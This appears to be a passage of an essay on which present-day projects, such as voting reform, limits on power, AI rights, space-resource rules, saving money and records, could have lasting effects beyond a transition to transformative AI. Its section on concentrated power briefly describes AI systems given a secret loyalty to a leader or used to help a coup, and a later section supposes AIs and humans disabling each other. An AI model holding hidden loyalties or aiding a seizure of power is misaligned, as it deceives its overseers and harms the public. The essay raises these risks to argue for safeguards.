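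Garfinkel's objections, from a 2018 talk, are older and more general. He pointed out that there are few historical examples of lock-in lasting even a few centuries. The clearest are choices about the major religions, some of which have lasted for thousands of years. There are even fewer cases where people could have predicted whether the result would be good. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were probably not coming soon, even if progress was rapid.

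The first of these points is weaker than it looks, since the people who tried to control the future were mortal and had to rely on successors they could not design. The second is harder to answer, because better technology for preserving decisions doesn't help people judge which ones are worth preserving. The strongest historical reply is only that some protections, such as freedom from slavery, remained good in conditions their supporters had never imagined.

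### Fixing a moral mistake

Slavery also shows how badly lock-in could go. If a European government had acquired this technology in 1750 and used it to preserve the most respectable opinions of the time, it would probably have made slavery permanent. Nearly every powerful state then allowed slavery, and the Philadelphia Quakers had not yet begun to discipline members who bought slaves. Campaigners could not have changed the minds of AI officials, and a revolt like the one in Saint-Domingue would have had no chance against AI soldiers. Benjamin Lay's protest in 1738 would have achieved almost nothing. If the lock-in had come in 1840, his protest might have contributed to a permanent ban. A lock-in in 1900 would have kept the ban, but also the colonial empires and the laws that denied the vote to most women.

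People today probably hold opinions of this kind without knowing it. According to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill expects most of us to be only dimly aware of which of our values will shock later generations. Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that MacAskill therefore wants to keep the "molten glass" of society fluid, because future people will probably know better than we do.

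Lock-in would also remove an advantage that reformers normally have, which is that other people can undo their mistakes. Suppose a reform is as likely to do harm as good. If people repeal harmful reforms at a rate of 5% a year and helpful ones at 1%, a harmful reform lasts 20 years on average and a helpful one lasts 100. The expected balance is

½ × 100 − ½ × 20 = 40 years of benefit

After a lock-in, good and harmful rules would last equally long, so their expected net effect would be zero. Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument for democracy, that voters don't have to know which policy is best as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the government. However, the repeal rates assumed here overstate how quickly harmful rules are removed. The three-fifths clause did harm for over seventy years because the people it benefited had the power to keep it.

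One response is to leave a permanent society able to change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) discusses a passage in which MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded and exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be even better. He has also proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend centuries working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible.

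Both ideas require somebody to enforce them. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to stop some cultures from displacing others, could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Goldstein and Salib add that growth of only 3% a year would make the economy more than 300 times larger in two centuries, so a reflection meant to come before any radical change would have to block even modest growth. Voting may not protect the future either, if those in power can design the voters. Even if a simple majority could always amend the constitution, nobody would do so if each new generation were designed to approve of every clause.

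## Which kinds of work today could have predictable effects after the transition?

People choosing a project this year have to decide before they know whether lock-in will come. The strictest practical rule is to count a project's effects only up to the transition and value later effects at about zero. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, offers this rule to animal campaigners as one reasonable response to short timelines. The rule favors projects that produce results within a year or two. Harris's example is the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps shrimp farmers slaughter their animals more humanely. Many campaigns aimed at companies would be too slow, since they take three to five years to make a difference.

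### Counting nothing after the transition

The rule comes from a short review that Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West wrote in 2025 for Anima International, an animal charity. They spent about three days on it and know more about AI than about animal campaigns. They expect a "paradigm shift" that will make most of our assumptions about the world and how to influence it wrong, and they think little will be the same by about 2035.

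The main example is a promise by McDonald's to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The promise can help hens after the transition only if McDonald's still exists, people still eat hens' eggs, the managers still feel bound by their predecessors' promise, and cages are still the cheapest way to keep hens. If each condition had a 60% chance of holding, independently of the others, the promise would have a 13% chance of still helping. One of the two reviewers added that a 40% rise in egg prices already gives companies enough of an excuse to abandon such promises, and that a world economy run by robots would give them a stronger one.

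An earlier study of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that such commitments stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West's rough alternative is nine years.

Vaintrob and West reject the argument that 13% could still matter because the number of animals alive after the transition might be enormous. They think uncertainty builds up so quickly after a paradigm shift that an effect is about as likely to be bad as good, unless somebody can give a concrete reason to expect otherwise. Their estimate of zero therefore depends more on possible good and bad effects cancelling out than on effects fading.

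One reader sorted the possible worlds of 2050 into six groups. McDonald's cage-free promise would be irrelevant in three of them, because no biological humans were left, food had changed completely or nobody wanted McDonald's any more. It would still hold in the other three, where McDonald's survived the upheaval, AI turned out like the internet, or nobody built AGI. The reader could not see why these last three deserved almost no weight. However, only the world where McDonald's survives an upheaval bears on Aird's question, because the other two contain no transition. Another reader pointed out that people in that world might be rich enough to pay for cage-free eggs anyway, in which case the promise would make no difference.

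The rule is a sensible default for work that depends on particular companies, products or farming methods. Vaintrob and West allow exceptions, and the one they favour most is guarding against bad lock-ins. US law, for instance, directs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If AI enforced such a law indefinitely, farms could go on raising animals after people had stopped eating them. Vaintrob and West also favour research and flexible capacity, meaning people and money that can move to whatever turns out to matter. They found no project in this area that was ready for large amounts of funding.

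Harris is less optimistic about the strict rule than about the other responses he lists. He worries that campaigners who pursue only quick results will make factory farming less likely to end before TAI arrives, and he thinks the long-run effects of ending it matter far more than a few years of reduced suffering. His objection assumes that some effects last beyond the transition, so it needs the kind of concrete reason that Vaintrob and West ask for. There might be such a reason for six kinds of work.

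### Better institutional decision-making

Aird's example was better decision-making in institutions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill makes some of the most concrete proposals, though he warns that he has not examined them deeply and that some may turn out to be harmful. One is to change how people vote. Approval voting lets voters mark every candidate they would accept, which gives a fuller picture of what they want than the single choice most elections allow. Researchers have recommended better voting methods for decades, but almost no major institution has adopted them, because a new method changes who holds power.

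MacAskill infers that the voting methods people choose for new institutions around the time of AGI could last a long time. Ignorance was never the main obstacle to better methods, so we should not assume that governments will adopt them once they have brilliant AI advisers. A successful reform therefore probably wouldn't have happened anyway, but it would also be hard to win.

Training officials to make better forecasts is easier to arrange and much less likely to matter in 2060, when AI systems may do the forecasting. Its value comes mostly from better decisions about AI during the transition, while officials are still making them. The same applies to MacAskill's suggestion that governments learn to use AI advisers early. He thinks governments are more likely to rely on that advice too little than too much.

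Whether improving a government has good effects depends on the kind of improvement, since a more competent government can also do more harm. Reforms that make a government answer to more of the people it rules are more likely to have good effects, as Britain's extension of the vote in 1867 showed.

### Legal limits on concentrated power

MacAskill draws on research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about how AI could help someone seize power. Leaders might build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to an institution. Someone might give a system a loyalty that nobody else can detect. Or a small group might have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or designing weapons. MacAskill suggests laws that require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, along with security measures that bind even a company's senior executives. He also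 wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, with oversight from several branches of government.

These rules govern how people deploy AI, so most of their value comes from their effect on the transition itself. Older limits on power, such as independent courts, can also have a carry-over effect. For example, they could stop a president from cancelling an election in 2075.

If AI workers and soldiers mean that a government no longer needs its citizens, something else will have to support the limits on its power. MacAskill thinks other countries could provide some of that support. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to the supply chain for advanced computer chips, and new factories take years to build. So these countries will have bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Other democracies could gain some bargaining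 power by building their own data centres or chip factories.

Of the six candidates, this one is the most clearly good, since a ruler whom nobody can restrain is dangerous in any economy. Goldstein and Salib similarly ask whether the usual arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after transformative AI and space settlement, and they conclude that liberal democracy remains the best approach. Particular measures can still backfire. For example, if several countries build up their AI industries to balance the leader, they may intensify an arms race. Many people also campaign for democracy already, so one more may add little, though MacAskill thinks that few of them work on the dangers specific to AI.

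### Moral concern for animals and AI systems

MacAskill expects nearly all beings in the future to be digital, because they could copy themselves quickly and live where humans cannot. If so, decisions about the rights of AI systems could affect far more beings than any earlier law. He fears that people will get used to owning AI systems and refuse to give them up. He also expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights. This makes human advocates more important than they were for slaves in Jamaica, who could rebel, because an AI system might be unable even to complain.

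In *AI rights for human safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, although both would be better off at peace. They think AIs would have a reason to cooperate if they could own property, make contracts and sue. The case for these economic rights is therefore mainly about the transition. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to keep humans safe. It would matter mostly for the AIs themselves, and if they can suffer, much of its value would come after the transition.

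Some campaigners try to make AI systems care about animals, for instance by writing training examples. Vaintrob and West doubt the effect will last, because companies may train later systems in completely different ways. They think a long-term commitment from a company, or a regulation, is more likely to last than a change to one model. They also point out that concern has little effect when competition pushes the other way. For example, farmers who came to care more about their animals would still struggle to sell meat at a higher price.

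Detailed rules are especially risky here. West gives the example of a declaration that every being has a right not to be genetically modified in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. This sounds good for animals, but if it became permanent, it might prevent people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain. He and Vaintrob prefer general principles to detailed rules, such as rules about hens, and the early British laws against cruelty support that preference.

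Contingency is probably lower for farm animals than for AI systems. If cultivated meat becomes much cheaper than meat from animals, animal farming may collapse whatever campaigners do now. Campaigners could still make a difference by preventing bans on cultivated meat, which Harris notes could last for decades.

### Rules for space resources

The sun emits more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill worries that a country or company with a brief lead in technology could claim so much of this energy that it would outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are around other stars. He thinks that, as things stand, whoever reaches them first will probably keep them.

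He proposes small additions to new laws and treaties. One would require international agreement for claims outside the solar system. Another would take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Few people specialise in space law, and hardly any of them expect rapid settlement, so one persuasive person could have an unusually large influence.

People negotiating a treaty about distant stars today would be in a similar position to Nathan Dane in 1787, when few people yet had a stake in the land north of the Ohio River. But the treaty would be much harder to enforce than his ban on slavery. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses the danger of "galactic anarchy", in which settlers are beyond the reach of any government, and considers superintelligent surveillance as a way to prevent it. Such surveillance would itself create a very powerful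 institution.

Rules for space could affect the transition itself by stopping one country from taking over the solar system. They could also have a carry-over effect if they still governed how people divided the stars in 2150. Postponing that division is easier to defend than any particular way of dividing them, since MacAskill says he does not know whether equal shares would be right or how to count digital people and future generations.

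### Laws with an expiry date

When people do not know what the right rule is, MacAskill recommends adopting one that is explicitly temporary. A new law or institution would lapse after, say, 20 years unless legislators renewed it. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, is a successful modern case. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined more readily because the first terms were not final.

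Jefferson's rule that laws should expire after 19 years would have had mixed results if it had applied to the laws of 1787. The three-fifths clause would have lapsed in about 1806 unless the slave states could get it renewed. Dane's ban on slavery would also have lapsed then, long before enough people in Illinois were willing to defend it. Expiry dates therefore suit rules that could turn out to be good or harmful, such as a first attempt at dividing space resources, much better than they suit protections against abuses that everyone can already recognise.

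If AI compresses centuries of change into a few years, a law that expires after 20 years will last far too long. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have performed a certain amount of computation. Expiry dates also only work alongside limits on power, because the legislature must still be free to refuse renewal.

### Saving money

A donor could avoid choosing among these projects by investing now and giving later. MacAskill makes a case for something like this in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 conversation with Tom Davidson about unfinished research. He thinks investors who take TAI seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. Charities now struggle to grow because good staff are hard to find, but AI workers could remove that limit. MacAskill also expects a period of extraordinary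 bargains, when donors who adapt quickly can buy useful intellectual work from AIs before governments and other large institutions do. The AIs might work on defences against pandemics, or on neglected subjects such as population ethics.

MacAskill would not stop giving, and he thinks some spending now would help donors give well later. The case for saving is also much weaker for small donors. In a draft, he suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, according to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply published by the charitable funding platform Manifund. Carol N thinks the right share is 30–50%.

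One of the reply's main arguments is that other donors will have far more money too, since many already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could provide half of all the funding this year by giving $1 billion. If they wait until their investment has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion, but other donors' AI shares will also have grown, and total funding might be $1 trillion a year. Their share of the funding would fall from 50% to 1%. If a donor's influence is proportional to that share, waiting makes sense only if the total funding can do more than 50 times as much good later as it can now. MacAskill's cheap AI workers might make that possible, but it is a demanding condition.

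Carol N also argues that organisations need time to learn and to earn trust, however much money they receive later. MacAskill himself worries that no amount of AI labour can speed up some kinds of real-world learning. And if donors wait until AI systems can run their foundations, humans may already have lost most of their influence. A reader of the reply quoted Zvi Mowshowitz's harsher objection that by then we will either have lost or be winning with plenty of money available. Carol N answered that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so in his view much would still be undecided.

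MacAskill wants donors to spend most of the money *during* the intelligence explosion, so his plan works through the transition. For a carry-over effect, they would have to keep some of it until afterwards. A clear advantage of waiting is that they would know what the new world was like before choosing what to fund, but the money would still have to be worth something by then.

#### Would property rights last?

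*On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to think that people will exchange their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. In the discussion of the paper, one reader defended the idea as a possibility. He expects companies to keep training AI systems to serve customers and obey national law. Superintelligent systems might then develop within the existing order, and the officials and investors in charge would have little time or reason to replace it. Another reader replied that newly powerful elites often use technological transitions to overthrow the old elites.

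In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people avoid seizing property, even when it would be easy, because they fear theirs will be next. He would let AI systems own property so that they too have something to lose. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said he believed this was the best way to protect humans but had not argued for that stronger claim.

History only partly supports Assadi, because owners can respect one another's property while taking everyone else's, as landowners in Peru did when they seized communal land. AI systems might respect each other's property but not ours. *Dos capital* raises a different problem, which is that AIs allowed to own capital will invest it better than anyone else and end up controlling all of it.

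Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that rich countries support large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, so people can keep a claim on wealth without being economically useful. But mass democracy and the welfare state grew up when industry had brought workers together in cities, where they could strike. If people no longer have that power, a promise of regular payments may be easy to break. Trammell and Ho compare ways of giving people firmer control, from voting shares to, at the extreme, a switch that would let each citizen shut down some of the machines. A charity that owns shares has more control than one that relies on a promise, but it still needs a court to enforce its rights.

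Property can also survive but lose its importance. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares today's investors with the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, whom factory owners quickly overtook despite starting with much less. If a fund grows fivefold while the economy grows fiftyfold, its share of the world's wealth falls by 90%. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the opposite argument, that once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes will never change. Old fortunes could lose ground during the transition, and the new ranking could then become fixed.

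These doubts alone do not defeat the case for saving. If an investment grows tenfold, the donor will have more to spend on average, even if property rights have only a one-in-five chance of surviving. The bigger problems are that a dollar may no longer buy anything important and that the donor may no longer want to buy it. MacAskill suggests irrevocably giving control to an independent foundation with a written constitution, which would preserve the donor's present values, including any mistakes in them.

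### Research fields and records

Discoveries are easy to store, but most would eventually have been made by someone else. If AI systems can do a century of research in a few years, they can probably repeat whatever people learned in the 2020s. Research on how to govern AI or recognise suffering in machines is valuable mainly if people use it before then, so its lasting effects would come through its influence on the transition. MacAskill's idea of paying AI systems to study such questions just before AGI is also meant to influence the transition.

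A field can have a carry-over effect if it changes which questions people later think are worth asking, as Anthony Benezet's books did for the British abolitionists. A few scholars who treat the welfare of digital minds as a serious question might have a similar effect. Nobody could be confident of this in advance, and a young field could also adopt a bad idea that is hard to dislodge.

Making records now could preserve information that would otherwise be lost. If nobody records the last ten elderly speakers of a language, no later intelligence can fully recover how they spoke. The same is true of people's memories of a massacre, or of private discussions in which officials decide how to use AI. Storage is cheap, and copies can survive even if the institution that made them does not. But records may have very little effect, like the Germantown petition of 1688, and some, such as lists of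 people's political opinions, would help a future dictator. The best records to make are therefore those that people could not recreate later and that would be of little use to an oppressor.

### Comparing the candidates

The entries in this table are judgments based on the arguments and historical cases, not measurements.

| Candidate | Where most of the value lies | Survival | Contingency | Sign |
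|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better decision-making | Through the transition, with some afterwards from voting reform | Fair for voting rules, poor for officials' skills | Fairly high for voting rules | Good if governments answer to more people |
| Limits on concentrated power | Through the transition and afterwards | Fair if power stays divided, otherwise poor | Moderate, and higher for dangers specific to AI | Clearest of the six |
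| Moral concern for animals and AI systems | Afterwards for protection from harm, through the transition for AIs' economic rights | Better for general principles than for detailed rules | Higher for AI systems than for farm animals | Good for general principles, doubtful for detailed rules |
| Rules for space resources | Through the transition and afterwards | Doubtful, because enforcement is hard | High, because few people work on them | Good for delay, unclear for any particular division |
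| Saved money | Through the transition on MacAskill's plan | Very uncertain | Low if other donors become much richer | Depends on who spends it and how |
| Research fields and records | Through the transition for most research, afterwards for records | Good for records | High only for what nobody could recreate | Mildly good, with some exceptions |

No candidate does well in every column. Records survive easily but may not matter much. Limits on power matter a great deal, but they could fail just when people need them most. If Dickens is right that present politics will have no force after AGI, most candidates would rate "very poor" on survival, with records the main exception.

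The candidates also differ in how much their value depends on carry-over effects. A treaty on distant stars has little value unless it lasts beyond the transition. Limits on concentrated power would be worth having even if their effects ended with the transition, so someone can support them without settling Aird's question.

### Dividing the effort

The alternative is direct work on the transition, such as making AI systems safe or preventing a race between countries. Aird himself would give most resources to work on lock-in events before or around the arrival of TAI. Harris, who spent years working to help farm animals, has moved most of his effort to AI safety, AI governance and the welfare of AI systems.

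It can be reasonable to give a little to the less valuable kind of work, because the best opportunities in any field go first. Suppose that direct work is nine times as important as carry-over work, and that in each field every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. If *x* is the share that goes to direct work, the best division makes

9 · ln(*x*) + ln(1 − *x*)

as large as possible, which happens when *x* is 90%. The other 10% goes to carry-over work, although it is much less important. If returns fell more slowly, the best share for carry-over work would be smaller, and it could be zero.

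This calculation applies to a whole community, so individuals do not have to divide their own time in the same proportions. A specialist in space law or a voting reformer may achieve far more in their own field than as a beginner in AI safety. Someone who has no such advantage and expects TAI within a few years has a stronger reason to work on the transition directly.
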